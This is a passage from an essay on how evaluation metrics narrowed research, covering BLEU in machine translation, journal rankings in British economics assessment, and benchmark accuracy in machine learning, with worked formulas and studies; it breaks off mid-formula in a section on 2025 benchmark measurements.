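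Church and his colleagues started a small workshop in 1993 because they wanted the field to include their work. It grew into one of the field's large conferences and came to resemble the main one, and Church complains that this left little room for anything else. Students were graduating with deep knowledge of machine learning but might never have heard of quantifier scope, which explains why "every student read a book" can mean one book or many. They might also not know Joseph Greenberg's universals, patterns that recur across the world's languages. Church found no mention of Pierce in three leading textbooks. Only one of them discussed Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's proof that simple neural networks cannot learn certain patterns, although the proof also applied to methods the students were using.

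Church gives the example of "politics", which is stressed on the first syllable, and "political", which is stressed on the second. The shift changes how people pronounce the "l" and the "t" as well as the vowels. Speech recognisers of the time made little use of stress, partly because they usually considered only three neighbouring sounds together, and the effects of stress extend further than that. Church expected researchers to exhaust the easy gains soon and then need phonetics and grammar they had never learned.

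In the 2010s, neural networks learned many distant connections from examples, without anyone writing rules for them. Church had suggested, with a question mark, that the field might return to Chomsky's and Minsky's side of the argument in that decade, but it didn't, at least judging by the scores. His students could have ignored quantifier scope and still built better translation programs.

They would have been less able to explain why the programs worked, or to contribute to the study of language, which the ALPAC committee had also wanted to fund. Church accepts that pattern matching gets products out sooner, but thinks it distracts researchers from the scientific questions. Training narrowed in this one profession, but little knowledge was lost, because linguistics departments went on teaching it. Church's own remedy was to send students to those departments.

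*Future of computational linguistics* (2021), a follow-up to the essay, replaces the pendulum's regular swing with a less orderly history in which research communities nearly die out and then grow again. In this account, the next dominant method can always be found in a community that seems marginal. Neural networks fit that description, but rule-based linguistics has not yet made a similar return.

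### BLEU

A translation program is harder to score than a speech recogniser because a sentence has many good translations. People can judge them, but slowly and at some expense. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM proposed an automatic score, BLEU, which measures how much of a program's output also appears in a translation by a person. Let *p*ₙ be the share of *n*-word sequences in the output that also occur in the human translation, counting each sequence no more often than it occurs there. Then

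BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4).

The factor *B* penalises short output, since a program could otherwise score well by translating only the words it was most likely to get right. If the output has *c* words and the human translation has *r*, *B* is 1 when *c* is larger than *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise.

Suppose the human translation is "the minister will resign on Friday". To keep the arithmetic short, the table uses only single words and pairs, so the score is *B* × √(*p*₁ × *p*₂).

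| Output | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *B* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the minister will resign on Monday | 5/6 | 4/5 | 1 | 0.82 |
| the minister resigns on Friday | 4/5 | 2/4 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

The output with the wrong day scores much higher than the one with the right meaning. IBM's researchers knew that BLEU was unreliable for single sentences. They intended it for whole collections of text, preferably with several human translations of each sentence, so that chance differences in wording would tend to cancel out. A consistent error would not cancel out, just as it did not in the German foresters' totals.

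In 2006, Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn showed that a program could shuffle the phrases of a typical translation in a vast number of ways without lowering its BLEU score, although most of the results would be much worse to read. They also found signs that BLEU consistently favoured statistical programs. In an official evaluation of Arabic–English translation in 2005, human judges ranked first an entry that BLEU ranked sixth, though that entry was unusual because English speakers had edited the program's output. But BLEU also greatly underrated Systran, a long-established commercial rule-based program, when the three researchers compared it with statistical ones. Statistical programs learn to reproduce the word sequences in human translations, and BLEU counts those sequences.

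Callison-Burch and his colleagues wanted to keep using BLEU to track changes to one program or compare programs of similar design, but thought it unsuitable for comparing programs that worked in very different ways. A biased score narrows a field most when researchers use it for that last kind of comparison, to choose between methods.

Benjamin Marie, Atsushi Fujita and Raphael Rubino reviewed 769 papers on machine translation from 2010 to 2020 and found that almost 99 per cent used the automatic score BLEU and about three-quarters used no other score. Over the same period, researchers proposed at least 108 metrics that they claimed were better. A growing share of papers relied on differences in BLEU alone, with no human judges and no test of whether the differences could be due to chance. Many authors copied rivals' scores from earlier papers without checking that the data were the same.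 An author who reported a new metric couldn't easily compare the result with ten years of published BLEU scores, so a better metric had little chance of being adopted on its merits.

BLEU did not stop the field from changing methods. Neural networks replaced the older statistical programs in the mid-2010s, and their developers used BLEU to show that the networks were better. It is harder to say whether BLEU held back any rule-based method worth keeping, because the programs that replaced Systran's rules eventually won over human judges too.

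The field's main shared evaluation, the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), has long relied on people for its official rankings. In 2022 the organisers of its competition for metrics put "Stop Using BLEU" in the title of their report and recommended neural networks trained to predict human judgements. The organisers of the 2025 general translation task used a mixture of trained metrics and language models to choose which programs people would judge. They warned that this automatic ranking might favour programs that generate several translations and use a similar metric to pick the best one. Most of the human judges then marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100.

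## British economics judged by journal rank in national research assessment

Since 1986, the bodies that fund British universities have graded each department's research every few years and allocated research funding according to the grades. The assessment was called the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) until 2014, when it became the Research Excellence Framework (REF). A panel of academics in each subject awards the grades. Journal rank was never an official score, unlike word error rate and BLEU, but economics departments adopted it because they believed it predicted the panel's grades.

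### From grades to money

Before 1986, universities received research money in proportion to their student numbers. After the spending cuts of the early 1980s, administrators concluded that they could sustain good research only by funding it selectively. Lee, Pham and Gu (2012) report in *The UK research assessment exercise and the narrowing of UK economics* (*Cambridge Journal of Economics*, 2013) that about 16.5 per cent of research money depended on assessment ratings in 1986, about half in 1989 and over 90 per cent from 1992.

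Under the current scale a panel grades each publication from 4* ("world-leading") down to 1*, or leaves it unclassified. It also grades the department's research environment and the effects of its research outside universities. Leaving aside adjustments such as the cost of each subject, a department with *N* researchers and shares *s*₄, *s*₃ and *s*₂ of its work at each grade received funding after the 2008 exercise in proportion to

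*N* × (7*s*₄ + 3*s*₃ + *s*₂),

and after the 2014 exercise in proportion to

*N* × (4*s*₄ + *s*₃).

Take two departments of equal size.

| Department | 4* | 3* | 2* | Funding per researcher, 2008 weights | Funding per researcher, 2014 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2.6 | 0.9 |

A's advantage over B grew from 1.6 times to 2.2 times, and work that the panel graded 2* no longer earned any funding. For 2016–17 alone, the funding bodies distributed £1.6 billion based on the results of the 2014 exercise.

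### The Diamond List

In 1986 each department submitted its five best publications. By 1996 it could submit four for every active researcher, which was more than the economics panel could read closely. Departments had to guess which publications the panel would like.

In 1989, the American economist Arthur Diamond published a list of 27 core economics journals, based on how often other articles cited them. British economists widely believed that the assessment panel used the list in that year's exercise. Economists had supplied the metric themselves, as psychologists had with the 0.05 threshold, although the government attached money to it.

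Lee and colleagues counted what English departments submitted.

| | 1992 | 2001 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of submissions from Diamond List journals | 18% | 28% | 39% |
| Correlation of that share with the department's grade | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Share of submissions in heterodox economics | 3.2% | 2.6% | 1.0% |

The figures for 1992 come from only 21 departments, and the last correlation is a different type from the other two, so its rise may mean little. Some of the growth in the first row reflects a switch from books to articles. Among articles alone, the share published in Diamond List journals rose from 31 to 44 per cent.

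"Heterodox" covers several schools outside the mainstream, including Marxist, feminist, ecological and post-Keynesian economics. Mainstream economists typically model people and firms as choosing their best option, in markets that tend towards a balance of supply and demand. Post-Keynesians hold that an economy can stay depressed for lack of spending and that finance tends to cause its own crises.

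### Hiring, doctoral training and the next panel

Departments soon used the list to judge economists as well as papers. After the 1992 exercise, mainstream economists made up over 80 per cent of new appointments. In their 2008 submissions, all five top-rated English departments stressed publishing in leading journals of this kind and based hiring and promotion on it. In *The Research Assessment Exercise, the state and the dominance of mainstream economics*, Lee (2007) recalls predicting from earlier exercises that heterodox economists would disappear from a growing number of departments or keep only a token presence.

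The later count partly supports him.

| Heterodox economists in England | 1996–2000 | 2002–03 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In economics departments with a research rating | 83 | 48 | 33 |
| In other economics departments | 47 | 58 | 45 |
| Outside economics departments | 24 | 48 | 57 |
| Total | 154 | 154 | 135 |

The number of heterodox economists in rated departments fell by 60 per cent, but the total number fell by only 12 per cent, because most of those no longer in rated departments were working elsewhere, often in business schools. The number of rated departments also fell, so some economists dropped out of the rated group without changing jobs. Even allowing for this, the average number of heterodox economists per rated department fell from about two to just over one.

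The move's effect on doctoral training may matter more than the fall in numbers. The number of departments with any research students in economics fell from 51 to 40 between 1997–98 and 2010–11, by which time the 13 leading English departments had just over half of the country's total. By 2012 nine of the 13 employed no heterodox economist. Students in those nine could still read post-Keynesian books, but nobody in their department built such models. Undergraduate teaching narrowed as well. In a government review in 2000–01, none of the leading departments listed anything beyond mainstream economics among the aims of its degree, although ten had done so in a survey six years earlier.

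Graduates of these departments are likely to become the lecturers, and eventually the panel members, in later exercises. The panel's chair chose members mainly from names that the Royal Economic Society put forward after consulting heads of economics departments. Over the four exercises from 1992 to 2008, 28 of the 30 members were mainstream economists. In 2008, 53 per cent of the members' own submissions came from Diamond List journals, compared with 39 per cent for all English economists, so members could prefer work in those journals without consulting the list.

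The number of English universities submitting work to the economics panel fell from 46 in 1992 to 28 in 2008. *An investigation into the role played by research assessment* finds that departments with lower scores were more likely to withdraw from the next exercise, and that by 2014 none of the universities created since 1992 submitted to economics.

Lee was a heterodox economist himself, and the paper ends by likening what happened to cultural genocide, so readers should treat its interpretation with some care. The counts can be judged separately. Their main weakness is that they begin in 1992, after the exercises had started, so they can't show whether heterodox economists were already in decline beforehand.

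### Why small schools of thought score badly

Citation counts favour large groups that publish quickly. The best-known ranking measure, the impact factor, is

citations this year to articles from the previous two years / number of those articles.

Suppose every article in two journals eventually receives 20 citations. Articles in the first journal get four a year for five years, while those in the second, which serves a different field, get one a year for 20 years. The first journal has an impact factor of 4 and the second has 1. Historians of economic thought are closer to the second case, since a good paper on Adam Smith does not go out of date in two years. They also write books, which departments had almost stopped submitting to the economics panel by 2008.

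Heterodox economists are further disadvantaged because they cite the mainstream, which rarely cites them. Jakob Kapeller and Leonhard Dobusch compared 13 leading heterodox journals with 13 leading mainstream ones. Within this group, 47.5 per cent of the heterodox journals' citations went to mainstream journals, while 3 per cent of the mainstream journals' citations went to heterodox ones. Heterodox economists therefore raise the rank of the journals that reject them. Their disadvantage is partly their own doing, because they also rarely cite heterodox schools other than their own.

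Many universities now use the Academic Journal Guide, a list compiled for business schools with grades modelled on the official scale. In the 2015 edition, no journal open to heterodox economics reached the top grade. The *Cambridge Journal of Economics* got a 3, while *Feminist Economics* and the *Journal of Post Keynesian Economics* got a 2 or a 1. Once the funding bodies stopped paying for 2* work, an article in either of the last two journals looked worthless to a research manager who trusted the guide.

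### Predicting the 2014 grades

Stockhammer, Dammerer and Kapur (2021), in *The Research Excellence Framework 2014, journal ratings and the marginalisation*, tested how closely the grades followed the journals. The funding bodies publish each department's submissions and its average grade but not the grades of individual papers. So the three economists averaged the journal ratings of each department's articles and fitted an equation of the form

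average grade = *a* + *b* × average journal rating + *c* × share of articles in unrated journals.

Journal ratings and impact factors accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in economics departments' grades. In an earlier version of the study, a 2017 working paper by Stockhammer, Dammerer and Kapur, the figure was 86 to 89 per cent for economics and about 60 per cent for politics and history.

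This is less damning than it sounds. Suppose a panel reads every paper and often disagrees with the journal's rating, typically by 0.7 of a grade, but as often upwards as downwards. Over a department's 80 papers the disagreements largely cancel, leaving a typical difference of only

0.7 / √80 ≈ 0.08.

The department's average would then follow the journal ratings closely even though the panel had ignored them. Michael Pidd and Jane Broadbent had access to individual grades in business studies and found this kind of disagreement in a sample of 1,000 publications. About half received the grade that the journal list implied, one in seven received a higher grade and more than a third received a lower one. The average grade still fell with each step down the journal ratings, from 3.2 for the top journals to 1.9 for the bottom ones.

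The evidence about what departments chose to submit is stronger. Half of the 2,388 articles sent to the economics panel came from just 19 journals, whereas it took 52 journals to make up half in politics and 63 in history. Only 56 of the economics articles came from journals open to heterodox work, and 42 of those were from the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*. Stockhammer and his colleagues found that these 42 were mostly game theory and laboratory experiments, with none they could class as heterodox. Without them, heterodox economics makes up under 1 per cent of the articles sent to the panel. Universities submitted four articles from the *Cambridge Journal of Economics* to the economics panel and 46 to the business panel.

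*Measuring research excellence amongst economics lecturers in the UK* reports that universities submitted the work of only 54 per cent of their economics lecturers in 2014. Publications in better journals helped to predict whom they chose, but more than half of the variation in their choices remained unexplained, so departments did not follow journal lists mechanically.

Walker, Della Giusta and Fontinha (2020), in *Initial Findings from the Consultation on the Impact of Research Metrics*, surveyed 540 economists, about a fifth of those in British universities. Among those in independent economics departments, 83 per cent said that journal lists played a part in hiring, and about 73 per cent said that they played a part in choosing work to submit to the national assessment. Many universities had by then signed the San Francisco Declaration, a statement against judging papers by the journals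 that publish them. Nearly 65 per cent of respondents agreed that lists foster a "research monoculture", and 60 per cent agreed that they motivate academics to aim for higher quality, so some respondents must have held both views, which may both be true.

### The panel's account of 2021

The economics panel gave its answer in REF2021's *Overview report by Main Panel C and Sub-panels 13 to 24* (2022). Two members assessed every publication, and statistical checks found only very modest differences between members' marking. The panel used citation counts in a few borderline cases. It received 2,128 articles from 207 journals and awarded 4* to articles from 63 of those journals. Most of the 4* articles had appeared outside the "top five", the journals that economists most admire. None of the 40 journals with ten or more submitted articles received 4* for every article.

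So the panel was not simply copying grades from a list. But a strong preference for certain journals would produce much the same figures, because the top five journals publish too few articles to supply most of the 4* work. The share of 4* grades within each journal would be a better test of such a preference.

The economics panel also graded 1,450 publications that the business panel had passed to it, almost 40 per cent of its workload. These scored lower on average than work submitted to it directly. The panel checked for bias and found that the two groups scored about the same once it allowed for the characteristics of the work. It also noted that the groups differed in their journals and their fields within economics. If journal and field were among the characteristics it allowed for, the check could not have detected a prejudice against particular fields. The panel reported that few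 direct submissions concerned economic history and very few concerned the methodology of economics. Both subjects were more common in the work from business schools.

### Italy's official list

Italy openly used journal rank to judge economics research, as British departments suspected their own panel of doing. For the national agency ANVUR's assessment of research from 2004 to 2010, the economics and statistics panel ranked journals and graded many articles by a combination of journal rank and citations. Marcella Corsi, Carlo D'Ippoliti and Federico Lucidi warned in 2010 that evaluating economists this way endangered pluralism. Since 2012, ANVUR's lists of top journals have also counted towards the national qualification that academics need for a professorship, so Italian departments know which journals matter.

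As a check, the panel sent a random sample of 590 articles to reviewers. Graziella Bertocchi and other members of the panel reported "fair to good agreement" between the reviewers and the formula. Alberto Baccini and Giuseppe De Nicolao disputed the comparison. The reviewers could see where each article had appeared, so the agreement may show only that they respected the journals.

### Other explanations for the decline

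Economics departments also narrowed in countries with no national research assessment. American economists have long treated the top five journals as decisive for promotion. In 2003 the University of Notre Dame, which wanted a department that could compete in leading journals, split its economists into two departments. In 2010 it closed the one with most of the heterodox economists. German universities consult a newspaper's ranking. British economists compete for jobs and readers in the same international profession, and would probably have moved somewhat towards its journals without the RAE. The exercise may have hastened the change and spread it to mid-ranked universities that had little hope of competing with Harvard.

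Many mainstream economists would say that departments dropped heterodox work because it was worse. In 2008, the Royal Economic Society's secretary-general wrote of the "mediocrity" of heterodox economists. That year's financial crisis made this argument harder to make. Dirk Bezemer later identified eleven people who had anticipated the crisis, and according to Stockhammer and his colleagues, none had published the relevant research in a leading economics journal. But Bezemer looked for people who had been right, and did not count how many economists of the same schools had predicted crises that never came.

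The crisis revived one neglected idea. Hyman Minsky, an American post-Keynesian who died in 1996, had argued that long calm periods encourage the borrowing that ends them. In 2009 Janet Yellen, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, titled a speech "A Minsky Meltdown". Minsky's question about where crises come from had value that journal rank had not measured, but this doesn't show that the rest of heterodox economics had such value too.

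The evidence that the exercises improved British economics is weak. In *The Objective Measurement of World-Leading Research*, Andrew Oswald examined 450 of the world's leading articles from each of two periods, 2001–08 and 2008–14. British universities produced 45 of the articles from the first period and 54 from the second, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Better evidence could separate these explanations. The funding bodies could test whether panels respond to the journal or to the paper by having readers, including heterodox economists, grade a sample of papers with the journals' names removed. Researchers would need to compare counts of British appointments from before 1986 with the same counts for countries without an assessment to isolate the effect of the exercise. It is hardest to settle whether the displaced work was weaker. Researchers could record each school's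 predictions now and check them in twenty years, but several more exercises will have taken place by then.

### Frege and Wittgenstein

The philosopher Donald Gillies made a broader case against the British system in *How Should Research Be Organised?* (2008). An assessment can fund bad research or refuse to fund good research, and guarding more strictly against the first mistake makes the second more common. Gillies thinks the second mistake is much worse, because one great discovery, which he calls a "pink diamond", repays the cost of many failures, and nobody can tell in advance where it will come from.

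Gottlob Frege laid the foundations of modern logic in work that most of his contemporaries dismissed. Ludwig Wittgenstein published almost nothing in 17 years at Cambridge, while he wrote the material for *Philosophical Investigations*. Gillies argues that Frege would have scored badly in a Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) and Wittgenstein would have had nothing to submit.

Gillies's examples of Frege and Wittgenstein are not evidence against journal rank in particular. Frege's peers read him and were unimpressed, so a panel that ignored journals would have failed him too. Wittgenstein's colleagues knew his unpublished work and elected him professor in 1939, which supports judgement by people who know the candidate. Gillies also picked his cases with hindsight. Other logicians were neglected with good reason, and a funder in 1880 could not have told them apart from Frege. Gillies could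 answer that this is why funders should spread money widely, which is a good answer if money is plentiful.

Another reply starts from Kuhn, whom Gillies uses to argue that assessment protects established science against revolutions. Kuhn thought that revolutions grow out of patient, conventional work, because only people who push a theory hard discover where it fails. On this view, protecting established work from challengers does less harm than judging one specialism by the citation habits of another, which stops the misjudged specialism from doing its ordinary work well. This fits the history of economic thought better than Gillies's argument does, because historians of economic thought lost ground in economics departments even though they were not revolutionaries.

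### Rules for the next exercise

Wittgenstein would still have fallen short of the 2021 rules, which required at least one publication from every researcher a university submitted, and an average of 2.5. In 2023, the funding bodies decided to drop the individual minimum for the next exercise, REF 2029. In December 2025, they set the weight of the component made up mainly of graded publications at 55 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for publications in 2021. Impact outside universities counts for 25 per cent, and strategy, people and research environment for 20 per cent.

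Under these rules, a department can employ a historian of economic thought, submit none of that person's work, and use colleagues' articles to reach the required number of submissions. The historian no longer lowers the department's average, but a manager who relies on a journal list still has no financial reason to hire another.

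## Machine learning judged by benchmark accuracy

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In the 1990s, its researchers began to adopt scored competitions like those DARPA had introduced in speech recognition. Eventually, leading conferences usually accepted a new method only if it beat the state of the art, the best score so far on a benchmark. A machine learning researcher can often work out a benchmark score in an afternoon, whereas British economists wait years for a panel to grade them.

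The score is usually accuracy, the share of test examples that a program gets right. A program that correctly labels 9,200 of 10,000 test photographs has an accuracy of 92 per cent.

Researchers chose many of the benchmarks themselves, often because the data were easy to get. In 1987 the University of California, Irvine, opened a public repository of datasets, and researchers came to rely on a few of them, including one about iris flowers. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues repeat Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that "legions" of researchers had sought the best classifier of irises or mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

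### Two decades of competing methods

Koch and Peterson base their history of the field from 1956 to 2021 on archives, 45 interviews and a keyword count across 90,000 papers that 14 leading conferences published between 1993 and 2018. The keywords belong to five approaches. For the years before 1993 and after 2018, they rely on interviews and documents.

In the 1990s and 2000s, no approach dominated. Decision trees, which classify an example through a series of simple tests, were popular early on, partly because people can read them. In the mid-1990s, many researchers turned to support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. These had mathematical guarantees about their errors. Bayesian models, which express uncertainty as probabilities, were fashionable in the 2000s. Researchers used neural networks throughout, though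 interest fell in the late 1990s because the networks were slow and difficult to train.

Computers were slow and datasets small, so these methods reached similar accuracy and researchers could choose between them on other grounds. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked authors for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. Under Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning, a good algorithm had to make few errors, learn quickly and need only a limited number of examples.

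So benchmarks did not narrow the field at first. Researchers competed on accuracy for some two decades while they pursued several quite different methods.

### Learning curves

Papers from those years often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose two methods perform like this:

| | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
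| Method A | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| Method B | 55% | 75% | 96% |

Suppose method A is more accurate when trained on 1,000 labelled scans, and method B is more accurate when trained on the full dataset. An author who reports only the final accuracy will conclude that B is better, but a hospital with 1,000 labelled scans should choose A. Koch and Peterson write that accuracy tables largely replaced learning curves, which took away a reason to design methods that need little data. They illustrate the change with one accuracy table and one learning curve. A count of learning curves by year would show how common they had been.

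Researchers later returned to these graphs for a different purpose. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI plotted the error of language models against training data, computation and network size, and called the smooth relationships they found scaling laws. Developers use these mainly to predict how much a larger model will gain from more data. In the 1990s, researchers were more likely to use learning curves to show that a method could work with less data.

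### ImageNet and AlexNet

In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. According to Raji and colleagues, it had 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the most popular benchmarks of the time. In the contest based on it, a program could give each photograph five labels, and it made an error if none was right. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

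Koch and Peterson describe AlexNet as nearly identical in design to a network that Yann LeCun built in 1989. The main difference was size. LeCun's network had about 10,000 parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns, and AlexNet had 60 million. AlexNet's designers could train such a large network because they used graphics processors, chips made for video games. The comparison slightly understates their contribution, since they also used a simpler type of artificial neuron that trained faster and a recent technique to stop the network memorising its examples.

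The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while Koch and Peterson's graph shows the output of other approaches staying level. They write that these approaches "effectively faded away" and explain in a footnote that the whole field was growing exponentially, so constant output meant a loss of relevance. For example, if researchers publish 500 papers a year on one method while the field grows from 5,000 to 20,000 papers a year, the method's share falls from 10 to 2.5 per cent even though nobody has abandoned it.

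A method with 500 new papers a year is in little danger of being forgotten. The field had narrowed because most newcomers took up the same approach, but specialists kept working on the older methods. Koch and Peterson themselves point out that millions of data scientists and academics still use the older methods.

One explanation for the shift is career incentives. When a paper's worth depends on beating the best score, the safest plan is to make a small change to the method that holds it. After 2012, researchers could also improve scores dependably by building larger networks and training them on more data.

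The revised version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that deep learning and benchmarking strengthened each other. Nobody can easily judge a large network by reading its design or proving theorems about it, so reviewers had to rely more on its score. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht complained about this in 2017 while accepting an award for work they had published ten years earlier, when reviewers held them to strict mathematical standards. They compared the deep learning of 2017 to alchemy. LeCun replied that preferring a method because it has a theory, when another works better, is like searching for lost keys under a street light when they were lost elsewhere.

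LeCun's reply is good if the aim is a program that works. But in making it, he concedes that the field had given up its theorists' earlier hope of working out in advance how badly a method could fail.

### Concentration in a few datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured narrowing in the data that researchers use. They took 26,691 papers from Papers With Code, a website that listed machine learning papers with their datasets, and grouped them into 133 tasks such as face recognition. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If a task has *n* datasets and researchers have used dataset *i* a total of *x*ᵢ times, the version corrected for small samples is

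*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2(*n* − 1) Σᵢ *x*ᵢ).

It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and approaches 1 if they use only one. For example, if a task has four datasets with 26, 7, 4 and 3 uses, the differences between pairs add up to 72. The formula counts each pair twice, so

*G* = 144 / (2 × 3 × 40) = 0.60.

This was the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The increase was weaker in language tasks, where some versions of their model showed no rise.

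Across the whole website, datasets from only twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Researchers also often used datasets made for other tasks. Only 7.5 per cent of the papers on generating images tested their programs on datasets made for that purpose. Koch suggested one reason in an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). An author may know of a more suitable dataset but choose a famous one because reviewers will take the result more seriously.

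Relying on a few datasets can do harm. Several of the most used face recognition datasets contained few dark-skinned faces, and police forces have used the technology on the people it recognises worst. But Koch stressed that his team had measured the risk of such problems, not whether they had occurred. Researchers also have good reasons to share datasets, because good ones are expensive and methods are hard to compare without common data.

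*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), which also uses data from Papers With Code, reports a similar result. The most popular 5 per cent of datasets in computer vision, and the most popular 10 per cent in language processing, appeared in as many papers as all the others in their field. Meta closed Papers With Code in 2025, so repeating either analysis now requires saved copies of its data.

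### Variety of topics

A field can use few datasets and still study many subjects. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) examined whether the range of AI research subjects had narrowed. They collected AI papers from a public archive of 1.84 million scientific articles, up to August 2020. A program then grouped words that tended to occur together in the abstracts into several hundred topics.

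One of their measures of diversity, the Rao–Stirling index, takes account of how evenly papers are spread and how different the topics are. If *p*ᵢ is the share of papers on topic *i* and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between topics *i* and *j*, it is

*D* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ.

Suppose a field has two topics at distance 1. If papers divide evenly between them, *D* is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If 90 per cent of papers are on one topic, *D* falls to 0.18. If papers divide evenly but the distance between the topics is 0.2, *D* is 0.1.

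By this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The rise coincided with the takeover by deep learning, which seems to conflict with the claim that the takeover impoverished the field. Diversity probably rose because the topics include applications as well as methods. Researchers were applying deep learning to more and more subjects, from medical scans to advertising, while topics connected with symbolic reasoning became less common. The field could therefore rely on a narrower range of methods even as its applications broadened.

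Klinger and colleagues also compared papers that had at least one company author with papers that had none. In random samples of 1,000 papers, the company papers were less diverse by every measure they tried. They then compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how much each published. Companies were narrower in 15 of 18 versions of this analysis, but judging by the reported t-values, the difference was statistically significant in only five. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including Stanford and MIT.

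### What influential papers say they value

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to see how their authors justified the work. The papers dated from 2008 and 2009, before AlexNet, and from 2018 and 2019, after it. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that annotators labelled over 3,500 sentences with the values they expressed. Two people labelled 40 of the papers independently, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

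Performance was the most common value, appearing in 87 per cent of the papers according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which cites the first version of the study. Only 15 of the 100 papers connected their work to a need in society, and one discussed the harm the work might do.

This shows what authors thought would persuade readers, but it doesn't measure narrowing. They also claimed efficiency and novelty very often, and engineers in other fields might praise performance just as much. Authors were silent about harm partly because conferences didn't ask them to discuss it. When NeurIPS began requiring a statement about social impact in 2020, authors wrote one.

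### Older methods that researchers had not tuned

If the field was losing knowledge, researchers would sometimes have overlooked older methods that worked. In 2019 Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach checked for this in research on programs that recommend products or films. Of 18 neural network methods published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, they could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple older methods often beat six of the seven. One such older method, which dates from the 1990s, recommends whatever similar customers liked. The seventh neural method beat the simple ones but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

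The original authors had beaten older methods too, or their papers would probably not have appeared. But most methods have settings that someone has to adjust, and authors had adjusted their own methods more carefully than their rivals'. Suppose two methods are equally good, and with randomly chosen settings each scores 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An author who tries 50 settings for the new method and keeps the best can expect a score of about 82.2. If the author runs the old method only once, its expected score is 80, and the paper will report an advance of about two points.

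Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim found the same problem in 2020 in metric learning, where a program learns to judge how alike two images are. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods from about 2006. But many had tested their new method on a newer, better neural network than the one used for the old method, and some had used the test images to choose their settings. When the three researchers gave every method the same network and the same amount of tuning, most of the improvement disappeared.

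*Position* (2024), which argues for publishing negative results, calls predictive performance a problematic measure of a paper's worth "and a noisy one at that". This criticism fits these cases well, because an honest report that the old method was just as good would have been a negative result.

The older recommenders were never lost, since their descriptions were in print and Dacrema's team got them working without unusual effort. But the habit of tuning them properly had become rare. The team also used accuracy scores to expose the problem, so the remedy was a fairer comparison under much the same metric. They had picked an area where people already doubted the claims. The advances in speech and image recognition are far too large for careless tuning to explain.

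### The age of citations

Researchers in language processing have also tried to measure forgetting by the age of the papers their field cites. Marcel Bollmann and Desmond Elliott found in 2020 that authors were citing more recent work than in 2010, although papers more than 15 years old had kept a fairly stable share of citations. In 2023 Janvijay Singh and colleagues examined about 70,000 papers and found that the average age of cited work rose steadily from 1990 to 2014 and then fell. About 62 per cent of all citations were to work from the previous five years, and 17 per cent were to work more than ten years old.

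A growing field will cite younger papers even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose the number of papers published each year doubles every *d* years, and authors cite earlier papers entirely at random. Most of the literature is then recent, and the average age of a citation is

*d* / ln 2 ≈ 1.44*d*.

If output doubles every eight years, the average citation is 11.5 years old. If it doubles every four years, the average is 5.8.

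In 2024, Hoa Nguyen and Steffen Eger reported that the average age of citations in several branches of artificial intelligence fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022. They thought the drop reflected how fast these fields produce new results and saw no special bias among language researchers. Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues partly disagreed. They compared 20 fields over four decades, found the largest declines in language processing and machine learning, and concluded that the growing number of papers did not directly cause them.

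Even a real preference for recent papers would be weak evidence of lost knowledge. Researchers stop citing an idea when it is in every textbook or when everyone has forgotten it, and an average can't distinguish between these cases. The comparisons by Dacrema and Musgrave are more informative because they tested whether the neglected methods still worked.

### Measurements since 2025

Researchers have continued to create benchmarks quickly. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that in a large sample of conference papers from 2020 to 2025, the share introducing benchmarks grew, especially after 2022.

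Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, asked whether influence over benchmarks had spread as well. They compared 418 large models with a public registry of 248 benchmarks for language models. Before 2021, no more than two new organisations a year had released a model. In 2023, 95 did so for the first time. To measure influence they gave each benchmark a weight,

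*a* = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars),

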